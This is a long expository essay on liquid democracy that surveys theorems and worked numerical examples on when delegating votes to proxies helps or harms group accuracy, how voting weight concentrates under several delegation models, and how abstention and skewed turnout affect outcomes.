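### Why every useful local rule can do harm

Kahng and colleagues prove that, for any α between 0 and 1, no local rule both has positive gain and does no harm. They take any rule that helps somewhere and build a network in which it does damage. A rule could avoid the problem in the star, for instance by telling members not to delegate when they approve only one neighbour, but if it has positive gain, it would still do harm in some other network.

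Under any rule with positive gain, somebody in some network must delegate. Say that this person approves k of their m neighbours and delegates with probability ρ. Because the rule is local, any other member who approves k of m neighbours also delegates with probability ρ, whatever the rest of the network looks like. We can therefore fill part of a new network with such members. They all know and approve the same k people at the centre, and each also knows m − k other members of this group, whom they don't approve. The remaining members of the network know nobody and always vote directly.

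This last group's competence must be chosen so that the correct option leads by enough to make direct voting safe, but by less than the number of correct votes that delegation will remove.

Under one cautious rule, a member who approves a single neighbour delegates only one time in ten. Suppose that 100,000 of a million members have a competence of 0.4 and all approve the same person, whose competence is 0.6. The other 900,000 know nobody and have a competence of 0.5133. When everyone votes directly, we expect 40,000 + 462,000 = 502,000 correct votes, which is 2,000 more than half. The standard deviation is about 500, so the majority is wrong in roughly one in 30,000 decisions.

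Under the rule, about 10,000 members delegate who would otherwise have cast about 4,000 correct votes. If the proxy is wrong, losing those votes lowers the expected number of correct votes to 498,000, and the wrong option wins almost every time. The proxy is wrong 40% of the time, so accuracy falls from nearly 100% to about 60%. Only 1% of the votes have moved, each to a clearly more competent person, yet the effective number of votes has dropped from a million to about 9,900.

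With k people at the centre, the same construction gives the wrong result at least whenever all k are wrong. If each has competence c, that happens with probability (1 − c)^k, which doesn't shrink as the membership grows. The theorem also holds if members can rank the neighbours they approve by competence, because everyone at the centre is equally competent and a ranking wouldn't help members choose between them.

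### How special the harmful networks are

The guaranteed loss is only a lower limit on the harm, and it can be tiny. If a rule requires ten approved neighbours before anyone delegates, and these have a competence of 0.6, all ten are wrong in about one of every 9,500 decisions. But if the votes are spread evenly over the ten, we can set the competence of the remaining members so that the result turns wrong whenever seven or more of the ten are wrong, which happens 5.5% of the time.

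A single bad network of each size is enough to violate the do-no-harm condition, so the theorem doesn't show how often bad networks occur. Kahng and colleagues note that both of their conditions concern extreme cases, and they leave the average gain over random networks to later work.

In the million-member example, delegation reduces accuracy only when the competence of the 900,000 lies between about 51.1% and 51.6%. If it were 52% instead of 51.3%, the correct option would win even without the 4,000 lost votes. Between about 50.4% and 51.1%, direct voting almost always gives the wrong answer, while delegation is right 60% of the time because a correct proxy adds 6,000 correct votes. In this network, delegation therefore helps over a wider range than it hurts, and the gain is larger than the loss.

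The shape of the network also matters. Chatterjee, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *When is Liquid Democracy Possible?*, found local rules that meet both conditions on several common kinds of network, including those in which everybody knows everybody and those in which nobody has more than a fixed number of neighbours. They also proved that, if nobody's competence is close to 0 or 1, a rule does no harm in any network when fewer than n^(1/2 − ε) of the n members delegate, for any fixed ε above zero. The number of correct votes varies by chance by roughly the square root of n, so a much smaller number of delegated votes has a negligible effect. In the harmful networks of Kahng and colleagues, the number of members who delegate grows in proportion to the square root of n, which is just above this limit.

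Even when every member knows every other, a poorly chosen delegation rule can make a group less accurate. Gilbert and colleagues describe a body in which one member is always right if a public report released after delegation is accurate, and right 40% of the time if it is misleading. The two cases are equally likely, so this member's average competence is 0.7. Everyone else has a competence of 0.6 in both cases and delegates to the member with the higher average. The group is then right with probability 0.7, whereas direct voting would almost certainly give the right answer. The same loss would occur without the report if one member had a steady competence of 0.7, because that member would attract the same votes. A rule that lets members delegate only if they approve many neighbours avoids the problem, since here they approve just one.

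Concentration on this scale also happens in practice. In the German Pirate Party, one professor's vote was "like a decree", according to *Der Spiegel*.

### When a less competent proxy is the better choice

Concentrating votes in fewer hands makes the result more variable, which hurts a group that is likely to be right but helps one that is likely to be wrong. Caragiannis and Micha (2019) use this in *A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy* to argue against the assumption that people should delegate only to those who know more.

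In their first example, just under half the members know nobody and are always wrong. The rest form a star in which the centre is very competent and the outer members are slightly more so. Suppose there are 201 members, of whom 100 are always wrong, the centre is right with probability 0.98, and each of the 100 outer members is right with probability 0.99. If everyone votes directly, the correct option wins only if all 101 members of the star are right, which has a probability of 36%. If the outer members delegate to the centre, the probability rises to 98%. The gap widens in a larger body, because direct voting needs more people to be right at once.

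The second example has five members with competences of 1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The fourth may delegate to the second or the third, and the fifth only to the third.

| Who delegates | Probability of a correct result |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 79.5% |
| Fourth to second | 67.5% |
| Fourth to third | 77.5% |
| Fifth to third | 79% |
| Fourth and fifth both to third | 70% |
| Fourth to second, fifth to third | 85% |

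In the best arrangement, the fourth member, who is right with probability 0.6, delegates to the second, who is right with probability 0.5. The first member is always right, so the group needs two more correct votes. If two proxies hold two votes each, the group gets those votes when either proxy is right. Giving both delegated votes to the most competent proxy available does worse than no delegation.

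When something affects many voters at once, delegating to people who are less competent on average can also make the group more accurate. In another example from Gilbert and colleagues, half the members have a competence of 0.6 whatever the later report contains. The others are always right if the report is accurate and right 30% of the time if it is misleading, for an average competence of 0.65. When everyone votes directly, a large body gets the answer right only if the report is accurate. If each member of the second group instead delegates to a different member of the first, the body is almost always right.

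### Worse than the better of two extremes

Caragiannis and Micha also doubt that a badly mistaken person would delegate to a well-informed one. They interpret a competence of 10% as 90% confidence in the wrong option, so a person at that level would regard a neighbour with 70% competence as misinformed. In their version of the model, members with a competence above one half may delegate only to clearly more competent neighbours, and those below one half only to clearly less competent ones.

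They then compare each local rule with two extremes, one where everyone votes directly and one where everyone who can delegate does so to a single "guru". They prove that if the approval margin is small, every local rule falls short of the better extreme by almost 1/2 in some networks. In these networks, the guru has followers who know nobody else, and the remaining members, the partisans, always vote the same way. The followers have a competence of 1/2, and the guru's is slightly higher. Since the followers are all in the same position, the rule gives each of them the same probability d of delegating.

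Suppose d is below 1/2 and the partisans' votes are such that the correct option wins only if the guru's vote and every follower's vote are correct. Full delegation then succeeds whenever the guru is right, which is about half the time. Under the rule, many followers still vote for themselves, and at least one of them is almost sure to be wrong, so the result is nearly always wrong.

If d is 1/2 or more, suppose the correct option needs votes from slightly fewer than half of the followers to win. Direct voting then almost always succeeds. Under the rule, at least half the followers have delegated, so those who still vote for the correct option make up at most about a quarter of all followers, too few for it to win without the guru. The result is therefore wrong whenever the guru is, which is nearly half the time.

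A follower can't tell the two situations apart, because they differ only in how people the follower doesn't know will vote. The theorem shows that no fixed habit of delegating suits both situations. It doesn't show that delegation is worse than both extremes at once, because direct voting also fails in the first situation.

A planner who sees the whole network would still have trouble choosing the best delegations. Caragiannis and Micha prove that maximising the probability of a correct result is NP-hard, so a fast method that always worked would also solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known. Even coming within 1/16 of the best probability is NP-hard. Their proof uses a network with one member who is always right and an even number of others who are each right half the time. If two proxies share the others' votes equally, the result is correct whenever either proxy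 is right, which has a probability of 3/4. Any other division gives at most 11/16, and deciding whether the network allows an equal division is NP-hard.

From this they conclude that if a coordinated search can't find the truth, voters acting independently can hardly be expected to. But the proof is about the best possible arrangement in specially built networks, and a group can be right nearly all the time with a much worse one.

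### Butterworth and Booth's defence

Butterworth and Booth (2023), in *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy*, respond to Caragiannis and Micha's critique and conclude that it has little or no relevance in practice. They argue that people choose proxies because they trust them, usually long before they know what the question will be. In their example, a mathematics PhD student with a competence of 0.3 on a technical question would rather delegate to a professor with 0.9 than to an undergraduate with 0.1, even if the professor's answer looked wrong to the student.

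That seems right, which makes it less plausible that mistaken people seek out even more mistaken proxies. Butterworth and Booth's claim that 99% of delegations fall outside Caragiannis and Micha's model is much weaker. They start from Pirate Party records, in which delegated votes rose to about 80% of the total while active users fell to about 10% of those registered. They extrapolate this to a system in which 90% of delegations are set in advance, and assume that trust also decides about 90% of the rest. But the records don't distinguish delegations set in advance from those made for a particular vote.

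The argument about trust also doesn't refute the theorem about the guru. The proof assumes that followers have a competence of exactly 1/2 and that the guru is more competent, which is the kind of proxy they would choose if their trust were well placed. Delegating in advance makes the problem worse, if anything, because a member who delegates before knowing the question can't consider whether that vote will be close.

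Butterworth and Booth make a stronger point about the search for the best arrangement. Delegation doesn't have to be optimal to be worth having, and they would compare it with the system it would replace, which in most countries is an elected parliament. However, Kahng and colleagues' theorem doesn't depend on optimal delegation either, since it compares a delegation rule with everyone voting.

Their remaining argument is that harmful structures would be rare patches in a large network, and that each would have a mirror image with the opposite effect. The mirror image of the 201-member example has 100 members who are always right, a centre with a competence of 0.02 and outer members with 0.01. Direct voting needs only one correct vote from the star, so it succeeds 64% of the time. But the centre is more competent than the outer members, so those who delegate upwards all choose the centre.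 If all of them delegate, accuracy falls to 2%, and if ten of the hundred vote directly, it is still only 11%. Delegating only to more competent people therefore lowers accuracy in both versions, so the effects don't cancel.

Having many voters improves accuracy only if the votes stay spread out and average competence is above one half. Butterworth and Booth accept the first condition, and their defence relies on "sensible constraints" such as a cap on each proxy's weight. Kahng and colleagues had already shown that a central rule with such a cap can meet both of their own conditions, if nobody's competence is too close to 0 or 1. The cap would have to be strict, because in the million-member example a proxy with just 1% of the votes reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to 60%.

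## The reply: delegation usually spreads power widely enough

Kahng and colleagues proved that every useful local rule does harm in some network, but such a network may hardly ever arise. Ariel Procaccia, who helped prove that theorem, later worked with six others on what happens in a typical membership. The main result of their paper, *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025), is that delegation almost never does noticeably worse than full turnout if the membership is large enough. The size required depends on how many people delegate, and it can be in the billions when turnout is low.

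### Random competences and no network

Berinsky and colleagues draw each member's competence at random from a fixed distribution, which rules out the finely balanced competences of the harmful networks. They also drop the network and let anyone delegate to anyone, because people often know of an expert they have never met. They keep the assumption that the question has a correct answer. Chatterjee, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid Democracy With Two Opposing Factions*, have since begun to study delegation on questions that have no correct answer.

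The model also no longer requires members to choose well. One function gives the chance that a member delegates, given their competence, and another gives how strongly that member favours each possible proxy. Members don't need to know anyone's competence, because the functions only describe tendencies, such as well-informed people attracting more votes. Since votes can now move to less competent people, chains of delegation can form loops, and the model counts every vote that ends in a loop as wrong.

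Both earlier conditions become probabilistic. A model does no harm if, for every ε > 0, the probability that delegation lowers a random membership's accuracy by more than ε goes to zero as the membership grows. It has positive gain if, for some distribution of competences, delegation turns an almost certainly wrong result into an almost certainly right one.

### Why two conditions are enough

Delegation does no harm if two things hold with a probability that approaches 1 as the membership grows:

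- The largest weight grows more slowly than the membership, so that its share of all votes shrinks to zero.
- The average competence behind the votes rises by at least a fixed amount, which is the same for every size of membership.

*In Defense of Liquid Democracy*, an earlier version of the paper by Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, contains the full proof. Suppose delegation raises the average competence from 54% to 58%. Among n members, direct voting at full turnout gives 0.54n correct votes on average, and delegation gives 0.58n. The direct count has a standard deviation of at most √n/2. By the variance formula for weighted votes, the variance of the delegated count is at most a quarter of the sum of squared weights. If no weight exceeds W, that sum is at most W times the sum of the weights, or Wn. The standard deviation is then at most √(Wn)/2, or √(W/n)/2 as a share of n.

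If W grows more slowly than n, this share shrinks to zero. In a large enough body, both counts then almost always stay within two percentage points of their averages, so the delegated count is higher, and delegation produces a correct majority whenever direct voting does. The same inequality implies that the effective number of votes is at least n/W.

This argument does not depend on the starting level of 54%. It works equally well at 50.1%, where a tiny shift in votes could otherwise change the result.

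Neither condition is enough alone. In the star, delegation raises the average competence by 13 points, but one person ends up with every vote. In the harmful networks of Kahng and colleagues, only about √n members delegate, so nobody holds a large share. But moving √n of the n votes can't raise the average competence by a fixed amount as n grows.

As an example of positive gain, suppose members' competences are spread evenly from 0 to 0.98. The average is 0.49, so a large body that votes directly is almost always wrong. If half the members delegate to a random member who is more competent, the average competence behind the votes rises to about 0.65, and the body is almost always right.

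These results apply as the electorate grows without bound, and the proof guarantees little for an electorate of fixed size. With a 4-point rise, its inequality guarantees that the delegated count stays within two points of its average 95% of the time only if nobody holds more than one vote in 12,500. The paper's three models of delegation give a better idea of how much weight proxies collect.

### Upward delegation

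In the upward model, each member delegates with the same probability p and picks at random among all the more competent members. To find the weights, we can add members one at a time, from most to least competent. The first always votes. When t members are in place, the next one votes with probability 1 − p and otherwise picks one of the t at random. The vote goes to whichever proxy already represents the chosen member, so a proxy of weight w gets it with probability pw/t. Large proxies therefore grow faster, even though members don't consider how many votes anyone holds. Probability theorists call this process an infinite Pólya urn, and Herbert Simon described it in 1955.

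Berinsky and colleagues prove that the largest weight almost always stays below n^δ, where δ can be any number above 3/4 + p/4. The first condition holds because δ can be less than 1, and the second holds because a fixed share of votes moves up by a noticeable amount. But when 90% of members delegate (p = 0.9), δ is about 0.975, and the bound rules out a proxy with more than half the votes only if n^0.025 is greater than 2, which takes about a trillion members.

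The expected weight of the most competent member says more about real electorates. Call it E(t) when t members are in place. It starts at E(1) = 1, and the next member adds pE(t)/t on average, so E(t + 1) = E(t)(1 + p/t). Multiplying all the steps up to n gives

expected weight = (1 + p)(1 + p/2) … (1 + p/(n − 1)) = Γ(n + p) / (Γ(n)Γ(1 + p))

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large n the expression is close to n^p/Γ(1 + p). Since Γ(1 + p) lies between 0.88 and 1, the weight is roughly n^p. Halpern and colleagues derive a general version of this formula but use it only to prove the limit. The figures below come from putting numbers into the formula.

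The same method gives the effective number of votes. A member who joins a proxy of weight w raises the sum of squared weights by 2w + 1, and a member who votes raises it by 1. On average, the sum is therefore multiplied by 1 + 2p/t at each step and then increased by 1. For 10,000 members, the results are:

| Delegation rate (all members) | Expected weight of the most competent member | Effective number of votes |
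|---|---|---|
| 50% | 113 | 1,020 |
| 80% | 1,700 | 21 |
| 90% | 4,100 | 4.7 |
| 95% | 6,400 | 2.2 |

If every absent member appoints a proxy, a turnout of 10% means a delegation rate of 90%. If all the absent members in the actuaries' election had delegated upwards, the most competent member would have cast about 8,200 votes on average, or 42% of the total.

Concentration does less damage here than it otherwise would because the weight goes to the best-informed people, but the damage can still be large. If competences are spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.65, 10,000 members voting directly are practically certain to be right. At a delegation rate of 90%, the average competence behind the votes rises from 55% to about 63%. But there are only 4.7 effective votes, so the correct share has a standard deviation of 22 points, and a normal approximation gives about a 72% chance of a correct result.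 The loss shrinks as the membership grows, as the theorem implies, but this body would need nearly two billion members to be right 98% of the time.

### Confidence-based delegation

In the confidence-based model, members who know less are more likely to delegate, and they delegate to someone at random. They need some sense of their own competence but don't need to know anyone else's. The average competence behind the votes still rises because the members who keep voting tend to be better informed. Suppose half the members have a competence of 0.5 and delegate 95% of the time, while the other half have a competence of 0.6 and delegate 85% of the time. Overall, 90% of members delegate, three quarters of the remaining voters come from the more competent half, and the average competence behind the votes rises from 0.55 to 0.575.

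Weights stay much smaller than in the upward model because members don't favour more competent proxies. Each member receives p delegations on average, each of these followers brings p more, and so on, for an average total of 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p) votes. When p is 90%, that is ten votes. Berinsky and colleagues trace a proxy's followers back generation by generation and compare this with a standard branching process, whose chance of reaching a given size falls exponentially with that size. The largest weight therefore grows only in proportion to log n.

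At low turnout, though, the multiplier in front of log n is large. With 10,000 members, the natural logarithm of n is 9.2, but the standard formula for the sizes of such families puts the largest weight at about 25 votes when half the members delegate, 350 when 90% do, and 800 when 95% do.

The effective number of votes is also lower than the number of active voters. It equals one divided by the chance that two random votes end up with the same proxy. Each vote passes through about 1/(1 − p) members, so the chance that two chains meet is about 1/(n(1 − p)²), and the effective number is about n(1 − p)². With 10,000 members and a delegation rate of 90%, 1,000 people vote but the effective number is about 100. Most of the reduction comes from the chains, since the effective number would be about 900 if absent members picked at random among the active voters only.

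In the example with competences of 0.5 and 0.6, 100 effective votes give a correct result about 93% of the time, whereas full turnout is practically certain to be right. With 100,000 members, there are 1,000 effective votes, and delegation is also practically certain to be right. The theorem therefore applies to large associations under this model, while under upward delegation at the same rate it would need about as many members as a continent has people.

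### A general lean towards competence

Berinsky and colleagues regard a third model, general continuous delegation, as the most realistic. Each member delegates with probability p, and more competent people are more likely to be chosen as proxies, but everyone has some chance. The function describing this preference must be continuous, so a slightly more competent person is only slightly more likely to be chosen.

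Here too the largest weight grows only in proportion to log n. If 90% of members delegate and they are three times as likely to pick a certain expert as to pick an average member, the expert receives 2.7 delegations on average instead of 0.9. But these followers are typical members, with ten votes each on average, so the expert ends up with about 28 votes. When people only lean towards competence, a chain often moves back down and can end anywhere, whereas in the upward model every step leads closer to the few people at the top.

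The proof accounts for differences between members by sorting their competences into a finite number of narrow bands and tracking how many followers each band sends to the others. Whatever the preferences, a member receives p delegations on average, which is less than one, so every tree of followers eventually stops growing. A steeper preference raises the multiplier on log n but doesn't change the log n rate. Interaktive Demokratie's *PERYCLES Presents Liquid Democracy Research in Paris* (2025), a news item from an organisation with an interest in the matter, describes a similar pattern in real systems, with the influence passed along chains shrinking exponentially.

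Berinsky and colleagues also compared the models with the choices of 168 people in six experiments. Participants who knew less delegated more often, and better-informed people attracted more votes. Some participants delegated to people less competent than themselves, which is inconsistent with purely upward delegation. But the groups had at most 50 members, and participants delegated in only 46% of cases. The experiments therefore support the general model only at delegation rates where even upward delegation spreads power fairly widely, not at the rates of 90% or more that low turnout implies.

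The models also assume that members choose independently. Most online platforms show delegations while people are still making them, and Li and Pournaras found that hiding them during this period produced a less concentrated network. The difference could be large. Suppose members choose one after another, and each member who delegates picks a proxy with probability proportional to the votes that proxy already holds. The weights then follow the same urn process as in the upward model, and the figures in the table apply. But the largest proxy is likely to be one of the first members to vote, who may know no more than anyone else. Neither the weights nor the average competence would then be a good reason to trust the result.

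### Putting the network back

Berinsky and colleagues drop the network, on which the theorem of Kahng and colleagues depends. Without it, the model can reflect that competent people tend to be better known, but not that one of two equally competent people may be known to thousands and the other to ten.

Delegation can still spread power widely enough when members delegate only to people they know, provided that each member knows a random set of others and the sizes of these sets don't vary too widely. Knowing is one-way in this network, so Anna may know of Ben without Ben knowing of Anna. Delegating within a random set of acquaintances then amounts to delegating within the whole membership with slightly different preferences. Every member is equally likely to be in anyone's set, so all are about equally well known. This excludes the star network and any association in which a few people are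 known to almost everybody. It also excludes the clusters that form around workplaces or towns, where the people a member knows tend to know each other.

The extension fails for mutual acquaintance too, because two people who know each other can easily delegate to each other. Suppose everybody in a large random network has ten mutual acquaintances and, with probability 0.9, delegates to one of them at random. A member who receives a delegation votes with probability 0.1, sends it back with probability 0.09 and passes it to someone else with probability 0.81. A delegated vote therefore has a 0.09/0.19, or 47%, chance of ending in a two-person loop, and the organisation loses about 43% of all its votes. If only half the members delegated, it would lose 4.5%. In their experiments, Berinsky and colleagues treated members of a loop as if they had voted directly. A real system can ask the two people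 to choose again, but an organisation with low turnout would have to ask many people, and many of them might not answer.

Chatterjee and colleagues avoid loops by returning to approved neighbours. A member who approves at least a certain number of neighbours delegates to one of them at random, and everyone else votes directly. In an example with 10,000 members who all know each other, competences are spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.65. Members approve those at least 0.1 more competent than themselves, and they delegate if they approve at least 1,000 people. The 40% of members with a competence of up to 0.53 then delegate. Everyone they approve has a competence of at least 0.55 and votes directly, so every chain has one step. Even the most competent members cast only about 2.6 votes each on average, while the average competence, weighted by votes cast, rises from 0.55 to 0.60. This is close to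 ideal, but it depends on 60% of members voting directly, which a body with low turnout lacks.

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, delegation beats direct voting by at least a fixed amount in every large network that is either complete or random with the same number of neighbours for everyone. Suppose, for example, that the margin is 0.1, average competence is between 45% and 50%, and more than half the members delegate. Each delegated vote gains at least 10 percentage points in competence, so the average rises by more than five points and passes 50%. They conclude that delegation suits networks in which people don't differ too much in how many others they know.

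Limiting the number of connections keeps weights bounded as the membership grows, but the bound can be too high to be useful. Gilbert and colleagues show that if no member is known to more than Δ others, no weight under their rules exceeds 1 + Δ + Δ² + … + Δ^L, where L is the greatest possible length of a chain. With Δ = 10 and chains of up to ten steps, the limit is about 11 billion votes. The first condition holds, because a fixed limit becomes a vanishing share of the total as the electorate grows. But every real electorate is smaller than 11 billion, so this limit would not prevent one proxy from holding every vote.

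Berinsky and colleagues also assume that voters err independently, which they accept is unrealistic. As the example of the misleading report showed, a proxy's average competence is a poor guide when one report can mislead many voters at once. Gilbert and colleagues propose that members delegate only to neighbours who would be clearly better whether the report is accurate or misleading. A guarantee for independent errors then carries over to each case, provided it holds for any sufficiently large choice among approved neighbours. However, when people who are good in one case are bad in the other, few neighbours qualify and little delegation takes place.

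A looser rule also accepts a neighbour who is much better in one case and slightly worse in the other. Suppose a neighbour must be at least 10 points better in one case and may be at most 4 points worse in the other. If the member chooses evenly between neighbours who are better in the first case and neighbours who are better in the second, expected competence rises by at least (10 − 4)/2 = 3 points in both cases. Gilbert and colleagues prove that no loops can form as long as the product of the two required advantages exceeds the product of the two tolerated disadvantages, here 100 against 16. This rule ensures that average competence rises, but in dense networks the weights may not stay spread out.

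## Whether to compare proxies with full turnout or with the people who vote

Cohensius and colleagues found that proxy voting was usually more accurate than a vote among only the active voters. Kahng and colleagues compared it with a vote by every member and found that it was sometimes much less accurate. Both results can hold, because proxy voting can be more accurate than a vote by the few people who would otherwise take part and still be less accurate than a vote by the whole membership.

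### How many voters match one good proxy

In the star network, the member at the centre is right 80% of the time and decides alone once everyone else delegates. The outer members are each right two-thirds of the time. If five of them vote directly, the majority is right 79% of the time, and if seven do, 83%. Full delegation to the centre is therefore slightly more accurate than a direct vote by five outer members, but less accurate than a direct vote by seven.

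This break-even point is an absolute number of voters, which depends mostly on how competent the voters are and hardly at all on the percentage turnout. Seven voters are 14% of a club of 50 and 0.035% of an association of 20,000, but they are right equally often in both.

| Competence of each direct voter | Voters needed to match a proxy who is right 80% of the time | Voters needed to match one who is right 90% of the time |
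|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 7 | 15 |
| 0.60 | 17 | 41 |
| 0.55 | about 70 | about 160 |
| 0.51 | about 1,770 | about 4,100 |

By coincidence, 1,770 is also the number of actuaries who voted in July 2026. If that many people vote on a question with a correct answer, and each is right 51% of the time, the majority is right as often as the member at the centre of the star. If each is right 55% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right. A large association therefore has little to gain from handing its votes to one well-informed person, even if nine in ten members stay away. By contrast, a meeting of five people who are each right two-thirds of the time gains 11 percentage points in accuracy by handing its votes to a proxy who is right 90% of the time.

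These numbers assume that voters err independently. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, considers 3,000 voters who each have about a 52.5% chance of being right and one expert who has about a 73.1% chance. If the 3,000 judge independently, their majority is right 99.7% of the time, and about 150 of them are enough to match the expert. But if they all rely on the same online post, their majority is right only 52.5% of the time, so no number of them can match the expert. Adding the expert to the vote doesn't help, because the others outvote the expert. Even if the expert's vote counts ten times as much as anyone else's, eleven people who have read the same post can outvote the expert.

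The comparison also depends on who uses the proxies. Suppose eleven outer members of the star would have voted directly, and the group would have been right 88% of the time. If all eleven delegate to the centre once the rules allow it, accuracy falls to 80%, so proxies make the result worse than the low turnout they were meant to fix. Li and Pournaras know of no study showing that people who would otherwise abstain from a real election delegate when they can. About one in ten Dutch voters uses a proxy in national elections, but we can't tell from that figure alone how many of them would have stayed at home.

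### Staying away is also a way of delegating

Strnad, a law professor who studies organisations whose members vote with digital tokens, argues that abstaining is a form of delegation. Suppose 20 of 100 members vote, 12 for one option and 8 for the other. If the 80 absent members had divided their votes equally among those 20, the result would have been 60 to 40, the same percentage split. Abstaining therefore has the same effect as delegating to all the active voters in proportion to the votes they cast.

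On this view, members who abstain already delegate to the people who vote, and appointing a proxy replaces that delegation with another. Abstaining leaves the balance among active voters unchanged, while appointing a proxy shifts it towards one of them. Whether the shift helps depends on how much weight the proxy already has.

For questions with a correct answer and independent errors, there is a formula for the ideal weights, which Strnad takes from a 1982 paper by Nitzan and Paroush. A voter with competence p should have a weight proportional to

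ln(p / (1 − p))

This is ln 4 for the centre of the star and ln 2 for an outer member, so the centre's vote should count exactly twice as much as anyone else's. The effect can be checked in a small meeting where the centre and three outer members vote, a coin toss settles ties, and other members stay away or delegate to the centre.

| Members who delegate to the centre | Centre's weight | Probability of a correct result |
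|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 78.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 83.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 81.5% |
| 3 or more | 4 or more | 80.0% |

One delegation makes the group more accurate. After that, members who want the right answer do better to stay at home than to delegate.

Low turnout can be more accurate than full turnout. If three members vote, each with a competence of 0.8, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the other two members, each with a competence of 0.55, also vote, they can change the result only when the first three split two to one and both newcomers vote with the minority. The first three are wrong by two to one 9.6% of the time, and both newcomers are then right 30% of the time, which adds 2.9 points. The first three are right by two to one 38.4% of the time, and both newcomers are then wrong 20% of the time, which subtracts 7.8 points. Accuracy therefore falls to 84.7%. Each newcomer would need a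 competence of at least 2/3 to avoid lowering it.

If fourteen such newcomers vote, accuracy drops to 79%, and about 120 must vote to restore it to its original level. Strnad calls this the "flooding danger" and warns against campaigns that push uninformed members to vote. The danger disappears in a body with thousands of independent voters, as long as their average competence stays clearly above one half.

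Strnad proposes partial abstention, in which members use only part of their voting power. In his example, 3,000 small holders have one token each and are each right about 52.5% of the time. One large holder has 27,000 tokens and is right about 73.1% of the time. If everyone votes with all their tokens, the large holder decides alone, so the group is right no more often than the large holder is. If the large holder votes with only ten tokens, the weights are ideal and the group is right 99.7% of the time, although only about 10% of the tokens are used.

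Members of the star could get the ideal weights in the same way if each outer member cast half a vote and the centre cast a whole one. Each member would need to know only their own competence and an agreed scale, not who the centre is. Delegation requires them to know other people's competence and to guess how everyone else will delegate.

Partial abstention works this well only if all members know exactly how competent they are and want the same thing. Strnad accepts that these assumptions are very strong, but uses them because a voting method that fails even under them is unlikely to work in practice. The requirements are even harder to meet when members share errors. The 3,000 readers of the same post would each have to cast 1/3,000 of a vote, so each would have to know how many others had read it.

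### When one side turns out more than the other

When members want different things, those who abstain still leave the decision to those who vote, including people on the other side. In the electorate where 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B, suppose that 20% of A's supporters vote and 40% of B's do. Out of 100 members, A gets 12 votes and B gets 16, so B wins. This is equivalent to splitting the absent members' votes in the same proportion as the votes cast, which gives B about 27 of the votes of the 48 absent A supporters.

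If a share d of the absent members on each side delegates to somebody who shares their preference, A gets 12 + 48d votes and B gets 16 + 24d. A wins when d is greater than 1/6. A modest delegation rate is enough because two thirds of the absent members support A.

The result changes if B's absent supporters delegate twice as often as A's. B then gets 16 + 48d votes to A's 12 + 48d and wins by four votes at any delegation rate.

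| A's absent supporters who delegate | B's absent supporters who delegate | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 12 | 16 |
| 10% | 10% | 16.8 | 18.4 |
| 30% | 30% | 26.4 | 23.2 |
| 30% | 60% | 26.4 | 30.4 |
| 50% | 100% | 36 | 40 |

Proxies therefore correct a skewed turnout only if delegation is less skewed than turnout was. When few people vote, it has to be a good deal less skewed. Suppose that 5% of A's supporters vote and 10% of B's do, so B leads by 4 to 3 and 57 supporters of A and 36 of B are absent. Even if B's absent supporters are only 1.7 times as likely to delegate, every extra delegation widens B's lead, because 36 × 1.7 is more than 57. As turnout approaches zero, the ratio has to stay below 1.5, which is the ratio of A's supporters to B's in the whole membership. (At high turnout the condition is looser, since few of B's supporters are left to delegate.)

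Whether delegation is less skewed probably depends on why people don't vote. Meir suggests that A's supporters may be less informed, or may find voting harder because of where they live or their social circumstances. A proxy helps someone who lives far from the polling place, but someone who doesn't know a vote is taking place won't appoint one.

Mistakes in choosing a proxy also raise the required delegation rate. If a quarter of the delegating members on each side pick a proxy who votes the other way, the required rate doubles from 1/6 to 1/3. If more than about 42% do, B wins even when everyone delegates.

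### How often low turnout changes the result

Nobody records what absent voters wanted, so estimates of how often their absence matters rely on surveys or models. Zachariadis and colleagues used a model to estimate 14% for proposals at US companies and 11% for those elsewhere. They assumed that insiders and investment funds always vote, and that other shareholders vote only if the benefit of winning, multiplied by the chance that their vote decides the result, exceeds the cost of voting. They then worked out which preferences would produce the votes and turnout that companies recorded.

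An invented company with 100 shares illustrates the mechanism. Insiders and funds hold 50 shares, about the US average, and cast 40 votes for a proposal and 10 against. Among the other 50 shares, the owners of 15 support the proposal and the owners of 35 oppose it, so it would pass by 55 to 45 if everyone voted. But the supporters in this second group see a comfortable lead and don't vote, while the opponents have a reason to. If the owners of all 35 opposing shares vote, the proposal fails by 45 to 40.

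In the model, supporters of the side that insiders and funds favour usually free-ride in this way, abstaining completely on 83% of US proposals and 80% of those elsewhere. The estimated share of unrepresentative results in the US ranges from 11% for proposals on takeover defences to 26% for management proposals on restructuring.

Making it easier to vote can make the result less representative. If voting is so hard that only 20 of the 35 opponents bother, the proposal passes by 40 to 30, as it would at full turnout. If voting becomes easier and 31 of them vote, it fails by 41 to 40. The result matches what the majority wants again only when voting is easy enough to bring out the supporters as well. In simulations, Zachariadis and colleagues found that easier voting made results more representative for some types of proposal and less so for others. Proxies also make it easier to take part,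 so they could have the same effect if the keener side uses them first.

These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, for example that shareholders differ in what they want rather than in what they know, and that insiders always side with management. Meir cites a much lower figure for company boards, where just over 3% of decisions would have flipped if everyone had voted.

For Swiss referendums, Meir reports a claim by Leininger and Heyne that higher turnout would probably not change the outcomes, though it would make them more legitimate in the eyes of the public. Some arithmetic makes this plausible. Let t be the turnout, and let m be the number of percentage points by which the losing side fell short of 50%. The result flips at full turnout only if support for the losing side is higher among non-voters than among voters by more than

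m / (1 − t)

Turnout in Swiss federal votes averaged 47% from 2011 to 2024, according to Li and Pournaras. At that level, full turnout would reverse a result of 55 to 45 only if support for the winning side were more than 9 points lower among non-voters than among voters. For a result of 51 to 49, a gap of 2 points is enough. Swiss non-voters are younger than voters, but that changes a result only if the generations disagree strongly or the vote is close. In an association with 9% turnout, a gap of 5.5 points would reverse a result of 55 to 45, while in a body with 90% turnout it would take 50 points.

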